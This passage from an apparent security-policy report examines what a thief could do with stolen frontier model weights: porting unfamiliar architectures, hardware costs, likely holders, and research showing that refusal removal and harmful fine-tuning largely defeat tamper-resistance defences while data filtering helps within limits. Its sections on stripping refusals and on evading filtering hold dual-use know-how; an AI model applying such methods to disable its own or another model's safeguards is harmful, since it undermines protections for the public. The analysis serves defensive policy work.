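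A tokenizer cuts text into pieces and gives each piece a number. Developers usually store it in a separate file from the model's weights. Without it, a model's inputs and outputs are numbers that nobody can read. Tokenizers also differ enough that engines need code for them. Weekly Project News' *Weekly GitHub Report for Llama.cpp* (2025) lists a contributor's proposal from late November 2025 to support Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear in llama.cpp, which included connecting its tokenizer as well as adding its attention layers. A missing tokenizer may be less of an obstacle for some stolen models, because OpenAI has published tokenizers for several of its closed ones.

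A chat model also expects its input in a particular prompt format, with markers that show where the user's message ends and the model's answer should begin. Often this format is all that existing software lacks to support a new model. When somebody asked llama.cpp's developers to support VibeThinker-1.5B, a small reasoning model, commenters pointed out that it shared its architecture with Qwen2.5, which already worked. Mainly the prompt format was missing. Using the wrong format can still cause failures. llama.cpp mistook the format of another model, Step-3.5-Flash, for that of an older one, and conversations in which the model used outside tools could crash until the developers fixed the problem in February 2026. A thief who lacks the format has a comparatively minor problem, because the underlying model still works and the number of possible formats is limited.

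The last possible gap is the number format of the weights. InfoQ (2025) notes that many of the best open models now come with their weights already stored at 8 or 4 bits, and that people run them on hardware made for those formats. A thief with different chips would have to convert the weights first. General compression tools can also have trouble with weights in unusual shapes. llama.cpp failed to load a version of Microsoft's BitNet, whose weights are extremely compact, because the rows of one block didn't divide evenly into the chunks the program expected. Myric, in *Qwen3.8 Flash Next APEX GGUF*, found that row lengths also made llama.cpp's most compact formats unusable for 51% of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's weights. The tools still run on that model, but they shrink it less than they would a model of the same size with a more conventional layout.

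### Weights alone, or weights with their code

How many of these gaps a thief faces depends on where the file came from. A machine that serves a model to customers needs access to the weights, code, settings and tokenizer, so a thief who copies a working installation gets everything needed to run the model. A thief who gets into a storage system and finds only the weights may face all of the gaps. RAND expected the architecture to be easier to steal than the weights. If so, many thieves who can steal the weights could also steal the architecture, but they would have to know to take it and might have to go back for it.

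Even with the developer's code, a thief may have trouble running the model. A large developer's software may rely on in-house storage and scheduling systems, or on chips that few others own, and the thief would have to separate the model's own logic from all of that. Still, an engineer can read the code, whereas guessing a missing rule may be hopeless. An engineer who rewrites the model for vLLM can also run the same text through both versions and see where the numbers differ.

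Gemini Nano, a small model that Google installs on phones and with the Chrome browser, falls between a released model and a stolen one. Gizmodo reports that its weights sit in an ordinary file on the user's computer, and Google told the site that the model had been on devices since 2024. Dejan, a company that examined the files, gives the size as 3 gigabytes and notes that Google keeps the model's definition secret. Millions of people therefore have the weights without a published architecture, which is roughly the position of someone who steals only the weights.

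But they also have a program that runs it, LiteRT-LM, which Google's *On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM* describes as open source. So anyone can use Gemini Nano without understanding it. Training it further with ordinary open tools would be harder, because those tools would need a definition of the model that they can read. Even Google's own modifications, called adapters, fit only the version of the model they were made for, and its *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* warns that each new base version needs a new set. A thief who trained an adapter for a stolen model and later stole its successor would have to train a new one.

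### How long a new design takes

Open releases give some dated evidence of how long software takes to support an unusual design. Alibaba's Qwen models are a good series to follow because Alibaba has twice published a preview of its next generation's architecture.

The earlier preview, Qwen3-Next, came out in September 2025. It mixes ordinary attention with a kind that uses less compute and compresses the text so far into a fixed-size summary. vLLM (2025) announced support on 11 September. The design was new to vLLM, but its developers had worked with the Qwen team, NVIDIA, IBM and Red Hat, and had taken code for the second kind of attention from Flash Linear Attention, an existing open project.

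llama.cpp took much longer. On 19 October the hobbyist lefromage, in *Qwen3 Next 80B A3B Instruct GGUF*, was offering compressed copies of the model with a warning that they worked only with an unfinished version of llama.cpp. They didn't work well. A group that supplies compressed models refused to make any for the time being, explaining in a Hugging Face discussion, SkyMind's *Qwen/Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking*, that even the smaller versions broke down completely after 139 tokens, or about a paragraph. The group blamed errors of numerical precision. The change that eventually added the model, llama.cpp's *model : Qwen3 Next*, has a log of corrections with labels such as "BROKEN: chunking" and "Nail in the coffin?".

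llama.cpp supported Qwen3-Next by about December, when its developers were correcting the number of layers listed for the model. Support therefore took at least five weeks and at most about three months. Good performance took longer. In February 2026 a user complained that a programming model built on Qwen3-Next produced about 7.7 tokens a second on an ordinary processor, when they had expected 20 or more, according to Weekly Project News.

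That slow port seems to have helped later. LMSYS says that Alibaba kept the same hybrid of two kinds of attention from the successor, Qwen3.5, through Qwen3.8. llama.cpp's public list of changes shows that somebody proposed code to support Qwen3.5 on 9 February 2026. Alibaba released the model six days later, on 15 February, according to *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026).

Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the second preview, changed the design again, and SGLang supported it on the day of its release, 26 August 2026. The standard version of llama.cpp couldn't load it at first. Myric published a converted copy that worked only with a patched version, and found that the converter had left out a block of 2.6 billion weights without any warning in its log. That block only helps the model write faster. By 1 September at the latest, the standard version supported the model and developers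 were already fixing that support, so the delay had fallen from months to less than a week.

Several things changed at once, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Myric notes that the second port needed no new low-level operations in llama.cpp, whereas contributors were still adding a fast GPU version of one such operation for the first port in late November 2025. Someone on the Qwen side had also written a competing port, but withdrew it in favour of the one that llama.cpp adopted. Coding agents had also become good, and several of the repairs in llama.cpp's *qwen4exp* carry the note "Assisted-by: Claude". One repair concerned an automatic test that had been passing even though the model's output was not a number, because of a quirk in how computers compare such values.

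These delays could overstate or understate how long a thief would need to get a stolen model running. The developer wanted each of these ports to succeed, and support on release day means that people did the work beforehand with the developer's help. LMSYS thanks fifteen people by name for the SGLang port, three of them from Qwen, and no such group would assemble for a stolen model.

However, much of that effort went into speed, and a thief may put up with a slow model for a while. A thief also needs only one engine to run the model and doesn't need the rest of the chain to support it. llamafile, for example, used to take months to support new models after llama.cpp did, though its developers have been trying to shorten that. The thief doesn't have to satisfy the volunteers who review changes to public projects either, and those reviewers are now a serious bottleneck. In *Contribute to 🤗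 Transformers*, Hugging Face asks first-time contributors not to submit work by coding agents because its staff can't keep up with the volume.

A stolen model may also become easier to run over time. If another laboratory publishes a model with a similar design a year after the theft, developers will add the missing code to existing tools, and the stolen file may then load with few changes. The model will be a year old by then, which matters a lot to a rival company but less to a criminal who just wants a capable assistant without account controls.

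### What coding agents change

Niels Rogge, a programmer, has added about 50 models to Transformers. Rogge's first port, in 2020, took weeks to months of spare time, according to Rogge (2026), *How I contributed a new model to the Transformers library using Codex*. In early 2026, Rogge gave OpenAI's Codex a recent video model, VidEoMT, and the agent produced a good first draft in about ten minutes. Rogge asked it to continue about ten more times, and reviewers approved the result after about four rounds. Converting the remaining published versions of the model took another 20 minutes or so. Rogge had tried the same thing with earlier agents, which failed, and dates the change to around December 2025. Cuenca, describing the experiment, says that porting went from days to hours.

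VidEoMT was a fairly easy case, though. It builds on a model that Transformers already had, and Rogge started from a copy of that model's code. The agent also had the researchers' code, one of their weight files, and instructions to make the new version's output match the original's exactly.

*The PR you would have opened yourself* (Hugging Face, 16 April 2026) describes nearly 15,000 words of instructions and supporting material that help an agent move models from Transformers to mlx-lm. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a shared program.) To develop them, a Hugging Face employee deleted the existing mlx-lm version of GLM 4.7, a model from Z.AI, and asked Claude to port the model again so that the two versions could be compared. The agent reads the published Transformers code, writes the new version, and compares the two layer by layer until it finds where they diverge. Hugging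 Face calls the Transformers code the "source of truth" and says it limits the agent's job, since the agent never has to write a model from nothing.

The post also describes errors that a casual user would miss. A mistake in how the model tracks word positions can leave short answers looking fine while long ones slowly get worse. Other mistakes only make the model slow. Even with a reference to compare against, someone has to judge whether some differences are acceptable, such as a 4% difference in the model's raw scores.

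Modular has a similar set of instructions for its own engine. In *Bring up a model with MAX skills*, Modular says it can't guarantee a correct result and advises users who get gibberish to have the agent compare each layer with the Hugging Face version. In *Open sourcing model bringup skill*, ehsanmok used the method on a model from the software company JetBrains and got 271 characters of output identical to the reference.

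All these agents had a public implementation to translate and to check their work against. A thief who took the developer's code could use it for both purposes, so an agent would probably be almost as useful to that thief as it was to Rogge, apart from the trouble of disentangling in-house software. If the thief had only the weights, the agent would have nothing to translate. It could still propose designs from the tensor names and shapes in the file and test whether the model writes sensible text, which may be enough for a model that resembles a public one. None of these ports shows that this would work for a model full of unpublished rules like Alibaba's phrase table.

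If the stolen model is already on sale, the developer's service provides a partial check, because the same question should get a similar answer from both. But the service returns only finished text, after any hidden instructions and filters have been applied. It doesn't show what happens inside each layer, which the agents in these accounts relied on to find their mistakes. An unreleased model has no public service to compare with.

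Anyone running a stolen model in private also has to find their own bugs. Hugging Face's *mlinter* describes models that passed every test and broke only later, when somebody ran them in a way nobody had tried. It took hours to find the fix, which was usually one line.

The accounts by Rogge and Hugging Face date from spring 2026, and coding agents have improved since, so they probably understate what an agent can now do with a reference, and perhaps without one. Even a stolen model that is very good at programming can't help with the porting until it is running, so people or another model must write the first version. After that, even a slow and slightly broken copy could help repair the software that runs it.

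## Running and adapting a frontier-sized model, and who could do it

Even with working code, whoever holds a stolen model needs machines big enough to run it. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Release* that a model with published weights is usable only by people who have the hardware, software and skill to run it. They were writing about open releases, but a thief has the same problem and fewer people to help solve it. The leading American companies do not publish the sizes of their closed models, so the largest open models are the best stand-ins for what a thief might take.

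### How much memory the weights take

A model runs fast only if its weights fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly Nvidia's) that do the calculations. The amount is easy to work out:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

By this calculation, a trillion weights take up 2 terabytes at 16 bits each and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Nvidia's H100, a common accelerator, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model of that size needs 25 of them at 16 bits and 7 at 4 bits. The table shows the same calculation for some real models. The Qwen sizes come from *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, an article by the technology analyst firm RedMonk. The size of A.X K2, a South Korean model, comes from *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

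| Model | Weights | Memory at 16 bits | H100s | Memory at 4 bits | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median model downloaded in 2025 | 406 million | 0.8 GB | 1 | 0.2 GB | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, small version | 27 billion | 54 GB | 1 | 13.5 GB | 1 |
| A.X K2 | 688 billion | 1,376 GB | 18 | 344 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 25 | 500 GB | 7 |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, large version | 2.4 trillion | 4,800 GB | 60 | 1,200 GB | 15 |
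| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 70 | 1,400 GB | 18 |

These are minimums, because a model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. Solaiman and colleagues put the extra at around 20%. That fits the instructions in vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*, which specify about 640 gigabytes, or eight H100s, to run a trillion-weight model at 4 bits. Long texts need more memory. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, needs eleven H100s at 16 bits, and a twelfth to handle the longest text it accepts. They priced an H100 at about $25,000 in early 2025, so the twelve chips alone would have cost about $300,000.

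### What an adapter saves

Fine-tuning takes much more memory than running a model. For every weight it changes, the usual method also stores a correction and two running averages of earlier corrections, so the total is about four times the size of the weights. Solaiman and colleagues put the memory needed to fine-tune all the weights of the largest Llama 3.1 at 3.25 terabytes, compared with 0.81 terabytes for the weights alone at 16 bits. By the same ratio, a trillion-weight model would need 8 terabytes, the combined memory of 100 H100s.

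An adapter avoids most of this. Most of a model's weights are in large grids of numbers called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights. The most common kind of adapter leaves this matrix unchanged and trains two thin ones, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product the software adds to the original. The narrow dimension, 16, is the adapter's rank. The two thin matrices hold 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, 0.8% as many as the original.

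If every matrix in a trillion-weight model had that shape, a full set of adapters would contain about 7.8 billion numbers. Each number takes 8 bytes, including the correction and the averages, so the adapters would need about 63 gigabytes. With the original weights held at 4 bits, the total would be about 563 gigabytes, which could fit on 8 H100s instead of 100. An adapter's size relative to the original matrix depends on the matrix's shape. For the 7,168-by-2,048 matrices in A.X K2's specialised sub-networks, an adapter of the same rank would be about 1% of the original's size.

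Training only an adapter reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning, and the finished adapter is a small file that is easy to copy. But the machines still have to hold the entire model and pass every training example forwards through all its layers and then back again. So somebody without the hardware to run a stolen model can't train an adapter for it either, while somebody who can run it needs only a bit more hardware. They also need training examples and somebody able to judge the result. Solaiman and colleagues add that adapters can perform worse than full fine-tuning.

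LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes training an adapter on the full Kimi K3 model for 12 hours, on the same chips that were running it. The model's score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 43.3% to 76.7%. The starting score is strangely low for such a strong model, so LMSYS probably tested it under tight limits, for instance on the length of its reasoning. The result is better evidence that the training works at this size than that K3 became much better at mathematics.

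### Kimi K3 as a test of scale

Moonshot AI announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights about ten days later. It has since brought out K3.1 Pro, but outsiders have documented K3 thoroughly. Most of K3's layers each contain 896 specialised sub-networks, called experts. K3 sends each token through only 16 of the experts in each of these layers, so it uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights per token. This reduces the computation but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the other 880 experts.

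K3's published files total 1.56 terabytes rather than 5.6, because Moonshot kept most of the weights at 4 bits through the later stages of training. The total is slightly more than the formula gives, since some parts use more bits. K3 therefore already has the usual saving from quantization. On its Hugging Face page, someone who runs a hardware advice website wrote that compressing K3 to 4 bits would let it run on eight H100s. Another user replied that K3 was already at 4 bits and that eight H100s have only 640 gigabytes of memory between them. The website's owner corrected the guide and said this was the third error the user had caught there. A thief with a private model gets no such corrections, although this particular mistake would become obvious as soon as the model failed to load.

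vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says K3 needs at least eight of Nvidia's B300s, which have much more memory than H100s, or sixteen of the slightly older B200s. It doesn't list H100s, but Hyperstack's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026) reports a successful run on 32 of them. K3's 1.56 terabytes should fit on 20 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, but the engine split each layer evenly among the chips, and K3's dimensions allow an even split only among 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. Sixteen H100s didn't have enough memory, so the run needed 32.

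Hyperstack rents out accelerators and has an interest in making this look easy, but it published the logs. The four machines were running K3 eleven minutes after the software started, and they used ordinary Ethernet connections. The price was $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for a 30-day month, at a discount rate that lets the provider take the machines back when it needs them. Buying hardware costs more up front. Users in the Hugging Face discussion estimated $550,000 to $660,000 for 22 new H100s, and up to $1.5 million for a complete cluster. One recommended sixteen small Nvidia desktop computers wired together for about $100,000, but had not yet got K3 running on them.

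Anyone who doesn't want to run K3 themselves can pay a company that hosts it. One of them, Baseten, received the weights early from Moonshot and worked with the engines' developers on unreleased versions, according to Baseten's *Kimi K3 is here. Try it now*. It ran the model on Nvidia systems that link 72 accelerators together. Google Cloud published a method for running K3 across two or four machines. Moonshot recommends groups of 64 or more accelerators for production use, according to Northflank, another cloud company.

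Umans AI, a smaller host, is the closest of them to a thief's position. *Kimi K3 from day zero* says that Umans had no deal with Moonshot and no advance briefing, yet served K3 on release day from the public download. It credits vLLM and SGLang with supporting the model the same day. They could do so because Moonshot had helped. Before the release, vLLM (2026) reported that Moonshot had contributed code for one of the hardest parts, reusing stored work when many requests begin with the same text, and that approved partners were already testing. Someone who stole a model with a new architecture would have the files, as Umans did, but would have to do the porting that others had done for Umans.

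### Compression, speed and the missing fine-tunes

Outsiders did a good deal of work on K3 after its release, mostly to make it smaller or faster. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, offers versions from 594 gigabytes up to the full 1.56 terabytes. According to Unsloth's *Kimi K3*, the smallest version picks the same next token as the original about 79% of the time, and an 861-gigabyte version does so about 90% of the time. A different token is often just as good, so these figures don't measure how often the answers are wrong. Still, the smallest version is clearly a different and probably worse model, and it still needs about 610 gigabytes of memory.

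Compressing a model this far takes skill. Unsloth used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to compare its own compressed file with a larger, 619-gigabyte version that someone else had made. The original model scored about 1.5, Unsloth's file scored 2.6 and the other version scored 54.6. Unsloth has an obvious interest in its own file looking better, but a difference that large suggests that a thief who worked alone and made only one compressed copy could easily end up with a bad one, and might not know that a good one was possible.

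Work on speed was more specialised. LMSYS's first working version of K3 produced about 44 tokens a second for a single user. Many improvements, some with code from Nvidia, raised that to about 113. LMSYS then reached about 423 by training a draft model, a small model that guesses several tokens ahead so that the large one can check them all at once. Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, trained and published its own draft model for K3. The method is public, so a thief can use it. But each draft model has to be trained to imitate one particular large model, and nobody will publish one for a model that only the thief has.

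How much the lack of tuning matters depends on what the thief wants to do. A small group asking questions would barely notice it, because the first version's 44 tokens a second is already several times faster than people read, but a business with thousands of customers would spend more on every answer.

Fine-tuned versions of K3 are harder to find. Nobody seems to have published a count of them, so a proper comparison with small models isn't possible, but it would be surprising if K3 had as many as the small Alibaba model described earlier. A student can fine-tune that model on one chip, but would have to rent something like Hyperstack's four machines to fine-tune K3, and most people who used the result would have to rent similar machines. RedMonk thinks people are very unlikely to run K3 locally at all.

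The contrast between theft and release is weaker for the largest models. A few companies did most of the documented work on K3, and a determined thief could hire people with the same skills. But those companies got K3 running well within days, while a thief who had to recruit engineers in secret could need months.

### A state-backed laboratory

A government-funded laboratory would have the least trouble running and adapting a stolen model. It could start from vLLM or SGLang and keep its changes private. South Korea's government supported A.X K2 as part of a project to build national foundation models. This isn't evidence that South Korea would want to steal a model, but it suggests that a mid-sized country can assemble the machines and staff to train one two-thirds the size of Kimi K2. Running a model takes a tiny fraction of the computing power needed to train it. China spends more than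 South Korea, and RedMonk describes an $8 billion national fund that helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai.

Such a laboratory might have trouble with its chips. The newest Nvidia accelerators can calculate directly with K3's 4-bit weights. On H100s, Hyperstack's engine had to use a different routine, one already written for other models. A laboratory that relies on chips the public engines support poorly would have to write such routines itself, which should be ordinary work for people who already train models on those chips.

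An intelligence service that stole a model would lose little without new community work on it. Volunteers might find uses or faults that the service's own staff overlooked, but it is unlikely to want thousands of adapters made by strangers for role-play and poetry.

### A rival company

A large AI company already has the accelerators and engineers, and uses many of the same tools, so for some purposes it would need little else. Its programmers could use the stolen model as an assistant, or the company could study how the model behaves or train its own model on the answers. None of these uses requires a draft model or a guide on Reddit. Training would require a great many answers, so speed would start to matter, but a company like that already has engineers who work on speed.

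Selling access would be riskier. The company would have to disguise the model, and customers could notice that it answered like another company's. It would also compete with hosts that serve K3 legally and share improvements to the same engines. When Shikhar Mishra, an independent contributor, published a faster version of one of K3's routines for H100s, vLLM's developers tested it and added it to their code within a day. A secret model with a different architecture would not get this kind of outside help.

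A smaller company is in a more awkward position. Renting machines like Hyperstack's would cost it less than a few engineers' salaries, and if the stolen model closely resembled an open one, a couple of competent people could probably keep it running. If it didn't, the company would have to bring in specialists and tell them what they were working on, which would worsen the dilemma described earlier. The company might instead use K3, which would be legal and come with everyone else's improvements, although K3's licence has restrictions.

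### A criminal group

Criminals can rent accelerators with stolen payment details or use accelerators that belong to someone else. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes "LLMjacking", in which thieves take over a company's paid access to language models and often resell it. Google's security researchers found cases with more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day. That sum would rent Hyperstack's 32 H100s for about two months, so the cost would not stop a successful group from running a model of K3's size.

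A criminal group might lack the staff to run a stolen model. The groups in Google's account specialise in breaking in and reselling access, work that doesn't require anyone who can repair an inference engine. If the model worked with existing software, they could follow a published guide for a similar model. If it needed new code, they would have to find an engineer or rely on coding agents. Among holders who would keep a model private, criminal groups would probably be hurt most by the lack of ready-made files and public troubleshooting. They would have less need for the model to run fast, unless they wanted to sell access to many customers.

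A breach in October 2026 gives some idea of what such groups are after. Fireworks AI, an American company, runs open models for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October it discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. It first said that the intruder had reached keys and other secrets that some customers had stored with it, but that there was no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November it said that, for a limited set of accounts, the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

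*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the two bulletins and describes the incomplete models as incomplete model weights. It isn't clear whether that means models whose training was unfinished or files with parts missing. Fireworks has not said publicly whose models they were. In a second intrusion, on 24 October, the intruder got in through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and ran an unauthorised workload on them. Nobody has said what the workload was, but the intrusion shows that intruders can get computing time on an AI company's machines as well as data.

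The attackers apparently aimed to sell access to language models. According to David, Fireworks linked the activity to a financially motivated group engaged in LLMjacking. As of mid-November, no public account had described any use of the weights. The misuse customers had reported involved keys and credentials. For example, Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said that a key it had given Fireworks gave access to a store of its data, and that credentials there led to a tampered extension, which its marketplace served for about eleven hours.

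The weights might have been easy to use. Fireworks' business is running open models, so many of its customers' private models are probably fine-tuned versions of open ones, which free engines already support. If a customer had trained only an adapter, the thief could have downloaded the matching base model from Hugging Face. Existing tools would be about as useful to a thief here as they could be, yet the group seems to have preferred keys. A stolen key gives immediate access to a strong model on somebody else's machines and at their expense, but the provider can watch what the user does and cancel the key. Weights would appeal more to a group that wants to do things no provider would allow.

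### An individual who posts the files

Someone who only wants to post the files doesn't have to run the model. They need a storage drive and an internet connection. A file the size of K3 would take about 35 hours to upload at 100 megabits a second, and as long to download at the same speed.

If this person did want to use the model, they could get the same tools but probably not the machines to run it. The smallest Unsloth version of K3 needs several times the memory of a well-equipped desktop computer. Making a similar version of a stolen model would be harder than running it, because Unsloth used the full 1.56-terabyte model to decide how best to compress it. The individual would therefore depend on other people's work more than any other holder would.

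Companies like Unsloth and Inferact would have the reasons described earlier to avoid a leaked model. Help would have to come from hobbyists and contributors like Mishra, and probably few of them could run a model the size of K3. A leaked model that large would mostly benefit those who already have large machines and don't mind where the file came from, including the state laboratories, criminal groups and less scrupulous companies that hadn't managed to steal it themselves.

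## Whether refusal removal would work on a stolen model

A stolen model will still refuse some requests. Developers limit dangerous uses by training a model to refuse, leaving dangerous subjects out of its training data, and running filters, monitoring and account controls around it. The refusals and the gaps in knowledge are part of the stolen weights, but the filters, monitoring and account controls are not.

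This changes how dangerous the model is, even though its weights are the same. Tse and colleagues explain that a company can assess a closed model as it intends to run it, with refusals and monitoring in place, but assessors of an open model have to consider what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it by fine-tuning. They conclude that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability. They were not writing about theft, but the same reasoning applies to a stolen model, which could be dangerous even if the company is right that its own service is safe.

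Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* explains that refusal training and filters guard against dangerous answers but don't change what the model knows. Removing the refusals therefore exposes the knowledge the model already has and adds none. A model that never learned virology would then answer a virologist's question, but its answer would be poor.

### Copies that never learned to refuse

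A thief might not need to remove refusals. Developers train a model on general text before teaching it to follow instructions and refuse requests, so their storage may hold earlier versions with little or no refusal training.

Those versions are less useful than they sound. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, some before and some after this later training. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving high scores to answers that complied and were specific and convincing. Before any tampering, the early version of a 7-billion-weight Mistral model scored 0.31 and the finished version 0.64. The early version probably scored lower because it followed instructions poorly, not because it was more cautious. A thief with such a copy would have to train it into a usable assistant, which is ordinary fine-tuning but takes the hardware described in the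 previous section.

A copy that the developer made for safety testing would suit a thief better than the standard model. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI fine-tuned its open model gpt-oss for harmful behaviour before releasing it, to see how dangerous outsiders could make it. They knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such a test. Such a test produces a capable model with weakened safeguards, which the developer must then store or delete. A company that runs these tests on its closed models should guard the test copies at least as carefully as the model it sells.

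### What happened to open models

If the thief has only the finished model, the best evidence is what outsiders have done to open models. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, found that refusal removal worked on many open models of 7 to 14 billion weights, but its success varied, as did the damage to the models' abilities, which was worst in mathematics. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared older and newer releases of up to about 32 billion weights and found that refusals were not uniformly harder to remove from the newer ones. The result depended on the pair of models, the method and the effort spent.

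Hossain and colleagues tested a wider range of tampering, including fine-tuning, and looked for the most harmful result from each model. They counted a result only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 on the harmfulness scale, including five specially trained to resist tampering.

When the researchers dropped the limit on lost ability, one of Alibaba's Qwen models fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro. The resulting model would agree to almost any request but give little help with most of them. A thief who checked only whether a stolen model had stopped refusing could ruin it without noticing, but could try again from the original file.

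Fine-tuning on harmless material also weakened refusals, with little loss of ability. A rival company that fine-tuned a stolen model for its own business might therefore weaken the model's refusals unintentionally.

### How far this extends to closed models

The stolen model would probably be much larger than most of the models in these studies. Hossain and colleagues ran a few preliminary tests on bigger ones. Under the same kind of tampering, a Llama model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for an 8-billion-weight Llama, and a Qwen model with 32 billion weights reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller Qwen. The larger models were no better protected in these tests, but even 70 billion weights is only a fortieth of the size of Kimi K3. The thief would also need software that supports the model's architecture, both to run the model and to alter it.

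The effect of closed developers' unpublished training is a bigger unknown. Young left Claude, GPT and Gemini out of the 2025 comparison because altering them would break their terms of service, and warned that the results might not carry over to models with new kinds of safety training.

Closed developers may have done less than open ones to make refusals durable. They can block answers, watch for misuse and close accounts, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this greater control as a reason flaws in closed models are harder to find. A company that expects no outsider to have access to its weights has little reason to train refusals to survive alteration, especially if doing so makes the model perform worse.

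Some evidence comes from closed models that companies let customers fine-tune through an online service, without handing over the weights. Casper and colleagues note that several of the studies in which fine-tuning undid a model's safeguards used such services. Refusals in those models failed even though the developer controlled the process and could inspect the customer's data. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* quotes a similar caution from Sirisha Rambhatla, one of the researchers behind TamperBench, that the weaknesses found in open models may not be unique to them.

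Closed developers might also have done more to strengthen their models' refusals. People constantly try to talk the models out of refusing, which gives the companies a commercial reason to do this work, and those that sell fine-tuning have a direct reason to want safeguards that survive it. Some of this work could also make refusals harder to remove from a stolen copy, but outsiders can't check without the weights.

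The first possibility seems more likely. Researchers who set out to protect models against people holding the weights have mostly failed, so a closed developer would need an unpublished method that works much better than theirs. A thief can also keep trying, because the developer can't update a stolen copy.

### Training that is meant to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals survive tampering, for example by simulating tampering during training so that the model learns to keep refusing.

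Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models with 8 billion weights each. On the two models that had finished their training, four of the defences left the average score after deliberate tampering within 0.04 of the undefended score. Two others cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, but the harmful answers largely persisted. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and did not lower it on the other two. A version of TAR that its inventors had released did somewhat better against the worst tampering, but it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model.

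The defences worked better against a deliberately weakened attack. After the researchers tuned one defence against this weaker attack, a Qwen model's score after tampering fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, the score was at least 0.82 in every configuration they tried. This kind of defence may therefore be useful against a careless customer of a fine-tuning service, where the company can limit what the customer does, but a thief has no such limits.

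Casper and colleagues found a similar gap between claims and tests. Papers proposing a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last for several hundred training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. That would only briefly delay someone who already has the machines to train a stolen model.

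### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Filtering the training data works better because it leaves less for a thief to uncover. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version of the filter a small model then decided which of those to keep. The strictest version discarded about 8% of the documents, and the filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

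The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests but badly on questions about the missing subject. The researchers then fine-tuned them on that subject for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not bring the knowledge back, as expected if the models had never learned it.

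Filtering the training data would protect a stolen model, within limits. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered well. A thief could therefore give a stolen model the documents its developer had withheld from training. The researchers reply that anyone who can find those documents can read them without a model's help. That is reassuring for a small model, but less so for a leading one, which could work through a thousand papers in an afternoon. Casper and colleagues point out that, although human experts search better than novices, nobody had compared how well large models with and without knowledge of a subject can use material they look up.

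A thief could also train the model on the missing subject for longer. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anybody able to run a hundred training steps could almost certainly run thousands more, and they think good training data would be harder to get. Their harmless stand-in for such data, with its test questions, cost more than $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues are less sure that data would be much of an obstacle. The need for it might well stop an amateur, but an intelligence service could pay that sum many times over and may already employ the experts.

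Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. It seems to work for whole fields of science, where the knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. It has not reliably made models less willing to produce toxic text or comply with harmful requests, neither of which takes special knowledge. Casper and colleagues report that filtering made little difference in one test on gpt-oss, and they suspect that the details of how a developer filters matter a good deal. Hacking is particularly hard to filter because attacking and defending a system take many of the same skills. Criminal groups are more likely to want help with hacking than with virology, so filtering may do least against the thieves most likely to misuse a model for hacking. It does nothing against a rival company that wants the model's general ability.

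Several leading developers have said that they filter harmful content from their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much harmful knowledge a stolen model would lack, and a thief couldn't tell until the model was running.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a closed developer could also keep sensitive knowledge out of the model and in a separate database, which the model could access only when working for a trusted user. A thief who took only the weights would not get the database.

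### Knowledge that the developer can detach

Filtering gives a developer one model with one set of gaps in its knowledge. If a vetted laboratory needs a model that knows virology and the public should have one that doesn't, the developer has to train two, which is very expensive for a leading model. AE Studio, an American technology company, worked with Anthropic on a method called GRAM that avoids the second training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the method.

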